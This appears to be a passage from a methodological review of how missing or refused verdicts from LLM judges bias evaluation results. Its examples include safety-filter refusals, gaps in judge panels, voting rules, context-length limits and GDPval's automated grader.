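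The dataset records which prompts are unsafe, so a researcher can fix this part of the problem by reporting results for safe and unsafe prompts separately. The results for unsafe prompts could still be biased if harmful responses trip the filter more often than harmless ones. The counts in *AfriGuard* don't separate harmful from harmless responses, so this concern is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

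Gemini's results also complicate comparisons between languages. It failed to judge 5% of the unsafe cases in English and 36% in the African languages, although the English prompts are translations of the same requests. A claim that a model is less safe in the African languages than in English would therefore rest on nearly all of the unsafe English cases but less than two thirds of the African-language ones. GPT-5.6 Sol judged almost everything, which avoids this problem, but its grades could still be wrong.

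Biosecurity screening shows a similar pattern. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked five language models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Whether the models engaged with a sequence depended heavily on whether it was a toxin stand-in or benign. Ali and colleagues conclude that a detection rate based only on answered sequences does not measure how well a model screens. Suppose a model refused 60 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and flagged 36 of the other 40. Its detection rate would be 90% on the stand-ins it answered and 36% on all 100.

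How to count the refusals depends on how the screen is used. If a refusal stops the order, refusing a toxin is a success of sorts, and refusing a benign sequence is a false alarm. If a refusal passes the sequence on to the next stage, every refused toxin is a miss. Ali and colleagues keep refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separate, so either calculation is possible.

The researchers in both of these studies were looking for refusals, but Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found theirs by accident while evaluating a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese. Their benchmark had six safety items, which Claude scored from 1 to 10. For two of the six, Claude refused to score any response, whichever model had written it. The software averaged the other four scores without indicating that two were missing. When the team searched its older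 reports, it found the same gap in all eight earlier sets of results.

The gap was easy to miss because Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful reply, so error-checking code doesn't detect it. Few scores are missing, but they make up a large share of the category. The team's final model averaged 9.00 on the four scored items. Depending on the two missing scores, its average over all six could range from 6.33 to 9.33.

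Claude refused the same two items for all six models, so every model's average covers the same four items and the averages can be compared directly. But with so few items the comparison is nearly worthless, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. Their main safety claim is based instead on a separate test of 218 prompts, which counts how often each model refuses. They have since changed their reports to show the number of scored items beside each average and the number of judge refusals for each model.

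Filters of this kind can also block the model under test, and the score then depends on whether blocked items are counted. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) used the model to answer medical questions, not to grade answers. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Anthropic's interface refused 1,115 of 1,122 items, and one more answer was unreadable, which left six to score. Three other models refused none. The reported rate of correct first diagnoses is 0.36%, which matches 4 out of 1,122 and so appears to count refusals as failures. Four out of the six scored answers would be 67%, but neither figure measures how well the model diagnoses rare diseases.

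The same study checked whether another model had stepped in. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocked queries pass to Claude Opus 4.8, but the interface listed Fable 5 as the model handling the call for all 1,945 refused items across the study's benchmarks. An evaluator who uses such a model as a judge can't count on a fallback to score the items it refuses. Even a working fallback would create a problem, because a different judge would be grading the sensitive cases.

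A judge's failure can also count against the tested model. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biological research prompts, using a panel of three judges to label each reply. The main run counted "non-responsive" replies as refusals. For a follow-up run, the researchers had to replace two of the judges, and the new panel had a judge failure that had not affected the original one. Under the original definition, this failure could have made some models look more prone to refuse. The researchers therefore excluded "non-responsive" replies from their definition of refusal for that run and disclosed the change. Anthropic's models were largely unaffected because the company's filter had blocked most of the replies in question, and the software recorded those as filtered without sending them to the judges.

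## Missing scores in two panels of judges

When several judges grade the same case and one of them fails, a researcher can drop the case, so that all the judges share the same set of cases, or keep it and combine the remaining verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, which tested an AI coach for dental hygiene students in October 2026, dropped such cases. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) kept them, and had human labels for measuring how much error the missing verdicts caused.

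### From 1.6% of scores to 10% of responses

The dental researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give students feedback on patient scenarios. They trained each of these "student models" on three amounts of data, and each of the six resulting versions answered the same 200 scenarios, for 1,200 responses in total. Five judges scored every response on seven metrics, such as correctness and safety, so a judge with no failures would return 8,400 scores.

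Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 137 scores (1.6%), Qwen3.8-27B failed to return 54, and Granite-4.2-30B failed to return 7. The two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, returned every score, but the researchers ran them through chat interfaces and warn that these two judges' figures may not be comparable.

Gemma's 137 missing scores affected 125 responses, or 10.4%. Nearly every missing score fell on a different response, so the share affected was close to the 10.9% expected if they were scattered at random. Because each response needs seven scores from Gemma, the same number of missing scores could have been confined to 20 responses. Adding judges can raise the share of responses affected. Across all five judges, under 0.5% of the 42,000 scores were missing, yet between 10% and 15% of the responses lacked at least one.

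The researchers avoided most of this loss by applying complete-case analysis to one metric at a time. If Gemma gave a response no correctness score, they left it out of the correctness results but kept it in the safety results. For their main comparisons, they kept between 378 and 400 of the 400 responses from the two models trained on the full dataset, depending on the metric.

| Metric | Responses kept (of 400) | From the Qwen student (of 200) | From the Granite student (of 200) |
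|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 378 | 189 | 189 |
| Completeness | 386 | 191 | 195 |
| Instruction following | 390 | 193 | 197 |
| Faithfulness | 394 | 196 | 198 |
| Safety | 398 | 199 | 199 |
| Relevance | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Hallucination | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Requiring all 35 scores for every response would have excluded at least 22 of the 400 responses, and possibly as many as 54.

A lenient rule for reading scores also kept coverage high. The prompts allowed five levels from 0 to 1, but the Qwen judge gave 671 scores between these levels. The researchers rounded them to the nearest level, which changed no judge's average on any metric by more than 0.015. If they had treated these scores as malformed, 8.6% of the Qwen judge's scores would have been missing instead of 0.6%.

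### Reruns that reproduce the gap

Of Gemma's 137 missing scores, 57 were for correctness and 50 for completeness. Only the prompts for these two metrics include a reference answer, which makes them longer. Gemma failed more often on longer prompts, so the two patterns may have the same cause.

The researchers reran the missing items on the three local judges and got the same missing outputs. They had set the judges' temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word. They concluded that the judges had trouble processing these responses and had not simply skipped them. The reruns do make a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, unlikely.

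Rerunning Gemma at temperature 0 reveals little about whether it could have scored the items under other conditions, because the rerun nearly repeats the original run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) re-checked judges on the same serving software at the same temperature, and 99.69% of the verdicts were unchanged. Reruns can still differ because the software that runs a model can add some randomness, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) point out in *RoPoLL*. Changing the temperature or the wording would have been a better test of whether the scores were recoverable. Plain retries are sometimes enough, though. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of fact-checking panels, retried unreadable outputs with the same prompt and obtained all 3,600 verdicts it needed.

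The dental researchers write that the missing scores "are not random", so they caution that their results cover only responses scored by the whole panel. The caution is fair, but the clustering shows only that the scores are not missing *completely* at random. The judge, the metric and the prompt length were all recorded, so the scores could still be missing at random.

Of the Qwen judge's 25 missing scores for instruction following, 19 were on responses from the Qwen student. If failures were equally likely for both students, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. This suggests that the responses themselves affected whether scoring failed, though it is one pattern picked out of many possible ones.

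How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026), a paper on complete-case regression, argues that whether a comparison is valid depends on why data are missing, and that classifying the gaps as random or not random isn't enough to determine this. Here both students answered the same scenarios, so scoring failures caused by long scenarios should affect them about equally. For correctness, each student lost 11 of 200 responses. If the lost responses deserved scores 0.2 lower than the rest, both averages would be 0.011 too high and the difference between the students would be unchanged. The comparison would be biased if the failures depended on the scores the responses deserved and removed worse responses from one student than from the other.

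Claude and GPT scored all 22 responses missing from the correctness analysis, so the researchers could have checked for selection bias by comparing those scores with the same judges' scores on the other 378. They don't report this comparison. They call the complete-case analysis their sensitivity check for missing scores, but a sensitivity check needs a second way of handling them to compare with the first.

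### Thirty-five responses that ran on too long

The study also had 35 responses that were cut off at the length limit. All came from the Qwen student: 24 of the 200 from the version trained on 2,000 examples and 11 of the 200 from the full-size version. Nearly all contained usable feedback followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text.

The judges received these responses unchanged, and Gemma failed to score them more often than it did the rest. It gave no correctness score for three of the 35 (9%) and no completeness score for five (14%), compared with about 5% and 4% of the other responses. The numbers are small, but they illustrate how poor responses can be more likely to go unscored.

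Removing the broken-off responses changed some results. The researchers counted a difference between the students as supported only if both local judges that had passed their screening, and at least one commercial judge, clearly favored the same student and no judge clearly favored the other. At full size, no metric met this rule with or without the 11 responses. The Granite student had the better average in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and metric, and in 26 after the removal. Removal had a larger effect for the versions trained on 2,000 examples. The Granite student was better on relevance and instruction following by this rule, but neither difference met it without the 24 responses.

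The results that include the broken-off responses are the better guide for choosing a coach, because a dental student would receive the rambling text too. Excluding those responses shows only how good the Qwen student is when it stops properly. The researchers kept both versions of the analysis and leaned towards the Granite student, partly because none of its responses broke off.

Of the three local judges, Granite had the fewest missing scores but was also the worst at noticing these failures. It gave the 35 broken-off responses an average correctness score of 0.936, compared with 0.935 for the other responses from the same two versions. The researchers dropped Granite because its rankings agreed too little with those of the commercial judges on six of the seven metrics. Gemma, which had the most missing scores, passed the screening.

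### When a missing vote counts as "invalid"

Jain and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then acted as judges and marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The researchers wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. People had labelled all the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could compare the estimates for those six with the human labels.

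More than 18,000 of about 193,000 judgements (9.7%) were missing, most of them because a program could not match the judge's verdict to the right item. Each judge had to copy back the feedback and its line number along with its verdict. The match failed if the judge paraphrased the feedback, wrote "line 3" instead of "3" or invented a label such as "partially valid". Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini had more missing judgements than larger ones such as Claude Opus 3.

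The judges also accepted far too much invalid feedback. Most correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback, but typically under 25% of the invalid feedback. The largest error by any judge was 17.6 percentage points, on a model whose true precision was 92.8%.

The obvious remedy was a majority vote, which called an item valid if at least eight of the 14 judges did, and invalid otherwise. Under this rule, a missing vote has the same effect as a vote for "invalid", because neither counts towards the eight. Jain and colleagues instead propose a minority veto, which calls an item invalid only if at least four judges vote "invalid". Under the veto, a missing vote has the same effect as a vote for "valid".

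| Feedback | "Valid" votes | "Invalid" votes | Missing | Majority rule | Veto by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 13 | 1 | 0 | Valid | Valid |
| Good | 7 | 1 | 6 | Invalid (wrong) | Valid |
| Bad | 9 | 5 | 0 | Valid (wrong) | Invalid |
| Bad | 9 | 3 | 2 | Valid (wrong) | Valid (wrong) |

The majority rule rejects the feedback in the second row even though seven of the eight judges that answered approved it. The last row shows that missing votes can also cause errors under the veto rule, by hiding objections. But only about 7.5% of the human-labelled feedback was invalid, so the veto rule can wrongly accept few items, while the majority rule can wrongly reject any of the remaining 92.5% or so. In a dataset where most outputs were bad, treating a missing vote as approval would be the more dangerous default.

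The veto also does better than the majority rule when no votes are missing, because it gives more weight to the few judges that object. It recognised 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2%. No voting rule could do well here, since every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid items.

### How much error the gaps caused

Jain and colleagues then repaired the data by accepting a near match between the original feedback and the judge's copy, standardising the line numbers, and mapping stray labels such as "incorrect" to the permitted ones. This reduced the missing share from 9.7% to 3.5% and the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8. The ten-point drop measures the bias caused by verdicts that the judges had given but the program could not match.

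An effect this large suggests that many judges failed on the same items. If each judge approved valid feedback 96% of the time and independently lost 9.7% of its verdicts at random, only about one valid item in a thousand would get fewer than eight votes, which would hardly affect the estimate. Shared failures are also consistent with the causes the researchers describe. For example, feedback on a range of lines such as "2-3" could cause errors in every judge that had to copy it.

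The errors below are in percentage points of precision. Each is the largest error among the models tested, except the last, which is an average over several tests.

| Method | Missing votes | Use of human labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 9.7% | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 9.7% | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote | 3.5% | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by four | 3.5% | To choose the threshold | 2.8 |
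| Veto by four, on held-out models | 9.7% | To choose the threshold | 4.4 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 9.7% | To estimate judges' error rates | 1.2 |

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from AICET, the National University of Singapore group that ran the study, compares the majority vote's error of 14.8 points with the veto's 2.8. This overstates the veto's benefit, because the first figure is from before the repair and the second is from after it. On the repaired data, the error is 4.8 points with the majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. The veto's main advantage is that its error stays low even without the repair.

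### Correcting for the judges' habits

The regression method doesn't vote on individual items at all. It estimates a model's precision from the share of its feedback that each judge approves. If *g* is the model's precision, *a* the rate at which the judge recognises valid feedback and *b* the rate at which it recognises invalid feedback, then

**share approved = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *b*)**

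If a judge recognises 97% of valid feedback but only 20% of invalid feedback, it approves the other 80% of invalid feedback. When a model's precision is 90%, this judge approves 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 95.3%, of its feedback. Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can work backwards from 95.3% to 90%. But because the judge approves most invalid feedback too, an error of one percentage point in the approved share becomes an error of about six points in the estimated precision.

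Fourteen models judging each other produce 196 approval shares, with 42 unknowns to estimate: one precision for each model and two rates for each judge. The regression finds the values that best fit the shares, with a penalty for straying from what the human labels show. The labels are needed because a high approval share could mean a good model or a lenient judge. With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled model was enough to match the best voting method, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

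The 1.2 is the average of six errors, each from calibrating on five of the six labelled models and testing on the remaining one. It is not strictly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the worst of six errors and so would usually be larger than an average. Still, with four or more labelled models, even the least favourable choice of calibration data beat the best voting method, so the improvement looks real. It did require about 200 hours of human work to label the feedback of five models.

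Missing scores barely affected the regression, probably because a judge that often fails to return a usable verdict also does so on the labelled models, so the fitted rates already account for these failures. This works only if the judge behaves the same way on the next model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that stable error rates are a strong assumption. If a new model wrote feedback that was unusually hard for the judges to copy, the correction could fail without warning.

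### Dropping the case or filling the gap

Dropping incomplete cases made sense in the dental study because its main purpose was to compare judges with each other, which is fairest when they have all scored the same responses. However, this meant the results covered fewer cases. Jain and colleagues wanted one precision figure for each model across all its feedback, so they needed a rule that could be applied even when votes were missing, and such a rule has to assume something about what a missing vote means.

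Requiring every vote to be present can waste good evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, took five votes on each case using differently worded prompts and left the case undefined if any vote was missing. But four "eligible" votes already make a majority, even if the fifth vote is missing.

Failed outputs can distort averages more than votes. Many panels report the mean of their judges' scores, and Acharya and colleagues note that software often records a failed output as a score of zero. If two judges give 4 out of 5 and the third fails, the mean drops from about 4 to 2.7. Across 13 judges, the average failure rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual cases. Acharya and colleagues propose replacing the mean with the geometric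 median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. A minority of false zeros can shift it by only a limited amount.

Leaving the failed judge out of the mean avoids the false zeros but changes which judges' scores are averaged. In the dental study, the five judges' average correctness score for the full-size Granite student was 0.869. Without Gemma, one of the more lenient judges, it would be 0.854. This 0.015 drop is as large as some of the differences between the two students.

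*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) also skips missing votes, but weights each remaining vote by how accurate that judge was on labelled examples. The result then depends less on which judges answered. But skipping a vote still treats the failure as uninformative, even though a judge may fail more often on bad answers.

Neither the dental study nor *Beyond Consensus* measured whether that was true of its own judges. The dental researchers had no expert grades, so they couldn't tell what a missing score should have been. Jain and colleagues were much closer to an answer, because their repair recovered roughly 12,000 verdicts and they knew which feedback was valid for six of the models. They report how the repair changed the overall error, but not whether the judges failed more often on invalid feedback than on valid.

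## Inputs longer than the judge's limit

Length is the easiest cause of missing verdicts to predict, because software can count the tokens in every case before it calls the judge. But even when recorded lengths explain the gaps, reweighting cannot correct for a hard limit of 4,096 tokens, because no cases above it have scores. Reweighting recovered the true accuracy in the example of the thousand answers because the judge had scored half of the long ones. With a hard limit, the researcher can report results for shorter cases only, assume that the long ones would have had similar results, or calculate worst-case bounds.

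### Dropping, cutting and splitting

The simplest option is to drop the case. This doesn't affect the verdicts on the other cases, but the result describes only cases that fit within the judge's limit.

Cutting the text keeps every case but changes what the judge grades. If the software keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of a long report, the judge scores only the opening. If it cuts a source document, a correct quotation from the missing part will look invented. Coverage stays at 100%, so the usual warning sign, a drop in coverage, doesn't appear. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted than when it was truncated. However, the truncated prompts were also the longest, so they may have been harder to judge even in full.

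Splitting the text into parts and combining their scores keeps every case and all of the text, but some faults don't show up in any single part. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists overall organisation and consistency between sections among the things a judge of long documents must assess.

The result also depends on how the parts' scores are combined. Suppose a log of an AI agent's actions has 50 parts, of which 49 score 10 and one, containing a harmful step, scores 1. The mean is 9.82, which hides the harmful step. Taking the lowest score would catch it. But if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, the lowest-score rule will flag about 39% of harmless 50-part logs and only 5% of harmless five-part ones, so long cases would look worse just because they are long.

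*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to make training data. It picks out the passages that matter for a comparison, has a strong model judge the responses from those passages alone, and then puts the other passages back. The reward model trains on the full-length text with the label from the shorter version. This works as long as the selection misses nothing important. Earlier methods, such as LongReward (2024), gave long cases to a powerful general-purpose judge.

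### Twenty-seven pairs over the limit

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer answers that the supplied documents support. One of their tests used 373 of the 400 test pairs in ContextualJudgeBench, a general set of preference pairs with source texts. They excluded the other 27, which exceeded 4,096 tokens.

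The paper doesn't break the 27 down by category, but its accuracy percentages are precise enough to infer the counts. The percentages for one reward model, Skywork-Reward, are consistent with a total of 400 pairs, and those for Ministral-8B with 373. The last two columns show Ministral-8B's accuracy on those 373 pairs before and after the researchers trained it.

| Category | All pairs | Pairs kept | Lost | Before training | After training |
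|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (three criteria) | 151 | 150 | 1 | 61.3% | 75.3% |
| Summaries: completeness | 50 | 47 | 3 | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Summaries: conciseness | 49 | 39 | 10 | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Summaries: faithfulness | 50 | 44 | 6 | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Refusal when the text has the answer | 50 | 43 | 7 | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| Refusal when the text lacks the answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30.0% | 78.0% |
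| All | 400 | 373 | 27 | 56.8% | 72.7% |

Summaries account for 19 of the 27 lost pairs. Coverage is 93% overall but only 80% for the conciseness of summaries. In the two refusal categories, the model has to prefer an answer when the text contains one and a refusal when it doesn't. Answering was right in all seven pairs lost from these categories.

The main finding holds despite the 27 missing pairs. Ministral-8B ranked 212 of the other 373 pairs correctly before training and 271 after it. Even if the trained model got all the missing pairs wrong and the original got them all right, the improvement over 400 pairs would still be 8 points, compared with the reported 16. The trained model's score is less certain, since it could be anywhere from 67.8% to 74.5% on the full set.

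Because of the limit, different models also seem to have been scored on slightly different sets of pairs. Gemma 2-2B's percentages are consistent with a total of 375 pairs, presumably because its tokenizer divides text differently. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B's percentages are consistent with scores on only 32 of the 50 pairs for summary completeness and 27 of the 49 for conciseness, compared with 47 and 39 for the trained version. The reported improvement from 54.3% to 67.9% after training therefore seems to compare results on different sets of pairs.

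The researchers could probably have scored at least some of the missing pairs. For their own legal benchmark, they allowed 8,192 tokens and kept all 156 test pairs.

Training had a tighter limit of 1,024 tokens. Franzone and colleagues report using all 1,600 of ContextualJudgeBench's training pairs, so the software probably shortened the longer ones instead of dropping them. If so, some responses were labeled as matching their source when part of the source was missing. Accuracy in judging whether summaries were faithful, which depends heavily on reading the source, did not improve. Missing source text could explain this, but so could the small share of faithfulness pairs in the training data.

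### Long prompts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reinforcing the attempts at a task that earn a reward. If the software cuts off a long prompt, the model may be rewarded or penalised for answering a question it never received in full. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) dropped such prompts from GURU, a dataset of 92,000 reasoning tasks. They also removed tasks with very large inputs, which could make the reward calculation unstable. In most domains a program checks the answers, and only the science tasks use an AI judge.

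Cheng and colleagues give the number of tasks before and after the first round of filtering. The percentages below are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Domain | Collected | Kept after first filters | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 162,300 | 118,200 | 27% |
| Code | 32,100 | 23,700 | 26% |
| Science | 232,000 | 31,700 | 86% |
| Logic | 16,200 | 13,600 | 16% |
| Simulation | 227,000 | 12,100 | 95% |
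| Tables | 15,300 | 10,300 | 33% |

These figures combine several filters, so they give only an upper limit on the losses from length. Duplicates explain the whole loss in mathematics, so the length filter removed almost nothing there. In code, duplicates explain 7.5 of the 26 percentage points lost. The remaining loss of about 6,000 problems includes both long prompts and problems whose reference solutions failed their own tests. In simulation, where models predict what a piece of code will do, much of the loss may come from a random cap of about 10,000 tasks per subset. Unlike a length filter, a random cap does not introduce bias, because it doesn't change the kind of task that remains.

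Dropping these prompts is reasonable, since a wrong reward can do more harm than a missing one. How much it hurts the model depends on whether skills learned on short prompts carry over to long ones. In GURU's experiments, mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables needed training examples of their own. Transfer from short to long prompts may work differently, but these results are a reason to test for it before assuming it.

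### Are long cases harder to judge?

The evidence that the judge would have graded long cases badly anyway is weaker than it first appears, which undermines one defense a researcher might give for dropping them.

*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested eight existing reward models on answers to web questions, restaurant descriptions and news summaries, all written from supplied source material. The models scored between 72.9% and 78.1%, compared with 88.8% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But *OpenGenAlign* also differs from RewardBench in its tasks and its criteria, which include whether a response makes up facts or leaves out information. A model based on Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.9% after training on 33,000 pairs of this kind, while existing reward models of the same size scored at most 78.1%. Much of the existing models' difficulty was therefore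 probably due to a lack of relevant training data. All the scores are also limited by the accuracy of the labels, which came from OpenAI's o3. It agreed with human annotators 81% of the time.

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of length better by keeping the type of task fixed. With fewer than 1,000 tokens of source text, most of the judges they tested did well, and one came close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all of them fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

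Their larger benchmark mixes seven types of task and goes up to 128,000 tokens. Here are some accuracy figures by length of source text.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Hermes-3-70B | 61.4% | 30.1% | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

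A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so a score of zero almost certainly means it returned no usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues also attribute the below-chance scores to judges failing to follow the required format. Hermes scored 9.6%, which would mean it gave no readable verdict in about four in five cases if it had guessed in the rest. Much of the apparent fall in accuracy therefore comes from missing verdicts, like the missing scores on longer prompts in the dental study.

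The two judges that improved with length, Gemini and Qwen, were scored on a different mix of tasks at each length, so their results don't show that long cases are easier. Of the benchmark's 140 safety cases, 107 are in the shortest group and none are in the two longest. Gemini got only 37.9% of the safety cases right, so it did better in the groups without them. The lack of safety cases can't explain Qwen's improvement, because Qwen did well on them.

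Newer benchmarks also suggest that the task affects a judge's agreement with experts at least as much as length does. Chen and colleagues collected outputs averaging 9,250 tokens. With a plain prompt, GLM-5.1 agreed with experts 69% of the time on the structure of scientific surveys and 75% on their content, although the surveys average nearly 29,000 tokens. On medical reviews averaging under 5,000 tokens, it agreed only 51% of the time. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the surveys, with 42% on structure and 33% on content, but reached 71% when checking the final answers of reasoning analyses that average 3,000 tokens.

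Longer inputs still make recent models less accurate on some tasks. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions about long texts. All three became less accurate as the texts grew, and they did worst when the evidence was near the middle. The models were answering questions, not grading responses, but a judge checking a response against a long source has to find evidence in much the same way.

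### Why training on half a response can work

A reward model may be able to learn from only part of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of every response in three preference datasets, trained reward models on the shortened responses, and tested the models on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
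|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |

Keeping half of each response matched or beat full text on two datasets and scored less than a point lower on the third. Training a language model directly on the shortened Skywork pairs gave a similar result. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 25.2% with half of each response and 24.9% with full text. With a quarter of each response it was 21.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 21.5%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the difference between a good and a bad response usually appears early in the text.

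Some losses don't show in the overall scores. When the model was trained on only the first 40% of each Skywork response, its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on chat but rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve test scores while moving a model further from what people value.

This result doesn't show that removing long cases is safe. Qi and colleagues kept every pair and every prompt, so no topic or type of task disappeared. They also shortened the responses after someone had labelled the full versions, whereas a judge given a cut response has to label the fragment. And because they cut by proportion, a 2,000-token response still contributed 1,000 tokens, while a pipeline that drops everything over 1,000 tokens would lose it entirely.

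RewardBench could hardly have revealed such a loss in any case, because its responses are short. Chen and colleagues report that they average 195 tokens and that half are no longer than 115. Across the seven common benchmarks they compared, the average ranges from 94 to 446 tokens. A reward model could therefore become useless on 5,000-token reports without scoring lower on any of these benchmarks.

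Zhang and colleagues provide a real example of this blind spot. They trained one reward model on 50,000 general pairs and another on the same pairs plus 33,000 from *OpenGenAlign*. The two models scored nearly the same on RewardBench, at 85.4% and 86.1%, but 74.0% and 86.0% on the *OpenGenAlign* test. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen little reason to include the extra pairs. The experiment measures the effect of adding a whole type of data, including its tasks and labelling criteria, so it doesn't show how much of the 12-point difference came from length.

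The gap can carry over to models trained with a reward model. Tang and colleagues generated two answers to each of 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, had a reward model pick the better one, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen answers. The language model improved on a long-text benchmark when the reward model had been trained for long inputs. Ordinary reward models did not guide it effectively. This is evidence that a reward model that can't handle long cases does harm, though the experiment didn't remove long pairs from an otherwise identical training set.

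### What larger context windows have changed

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Many ordinary cases now fit in large windows, but that doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Tang and colleagues used two standard methods to extend one reward model's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Both made the model somewhat better on long inputs but considerably worse on short ones.

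Cheaper judges also have hard input limits. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models, which return a probability for each allowed label without writing any text. Such a judge can't break the required format with extra text, but it can still reject an input that is too long. Two of the models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, did so, and Subramanian counted the failed calls as wrong answers. Their scores on long inputs therefore combine missing verdicts with incorrect ones. Even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs.

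A developer could use a cheap judge for cases that fit its limit and send longer ones to a larger model. Subramanian did something similar for uncertain cases in LLMBar, a test of judges. Sending 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same accuracy, 91.7%, as using Opus for all of them. Routing by length would restore coverage, but any difference in results between long and short cases could then be partly due to the change of judge.

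The problem is most likely to persist with agent transcripts. They record every step of a task, including the text of web pages and the output of programs, so they can grow far longer than any final answer. Tang and colleagues note that the record of a single research task can exceed 10,000 tokens. That fits easily in a current context window, but longer tasks produce longer records, and the evidence a judge needs may be one step in the middle. The results on long texts give good reason for this concern, but they don't measure how often judges fail on transcripts or whether the failures are mostly on transcripts where the agent did something wrong.

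## Work tasks the automated grader could not grade

A judge may also be unable to open, play or run the work it has to grade, even when that work is short. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced the GDPval benchmark to track how well models do economically valuable work. GDPval includes such tasks because it tests models on what professionals produce, such as spreadsheets, legal briefs, engineering drawings and edited video.

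*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that an experienced professional made. The work takes a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 tasks, five per occupation.

### Expert graders and an automated one

The benchmark's main scores come from experts in the relevant occupation, so an AI judge's failures can't affect them. The experts compare unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour for each comparison. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

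OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which makes the same kind of comparison faster and more cheaply. OpenAI offers it to other researchers as an experimental service and still recommends expert grading. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks (5.5%) as ungradable for it, and list four limitations:

- It has no internet access, so it can't grade a task such as finding music online and downloading it.
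- It can run only Python, so it can't properly test software written in other languages.
- It lacks some fonts, so certain human deliverables look different from how they would on a computer that has them.
- Its speech transcription is limited, and it struggles with sounds other than voices.

When a font is missing, the grader still returns a verdict, but it is judging a distorted page. Since the problem affects human deliverables, the error would presumably favour the model. Patwardhan and colleagues say the grader often couldn't grade the 12 excluded tasks or was less likely to grade them reliably, so the exclusion covers unreliable verdicts as well as missing ones.

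The grading service seems to return verdicts for most of the 12 "ungradable" tasks. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark that runs in UK AISI's Inspect software, describes a test with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The service graded 219 of the 220 tasks, and the remaining one failed because a call took longer than an hour, so at least 11 of the 12 apparently received a grade. Anyone who uses the service without removing these tasks will include their grades in the average.

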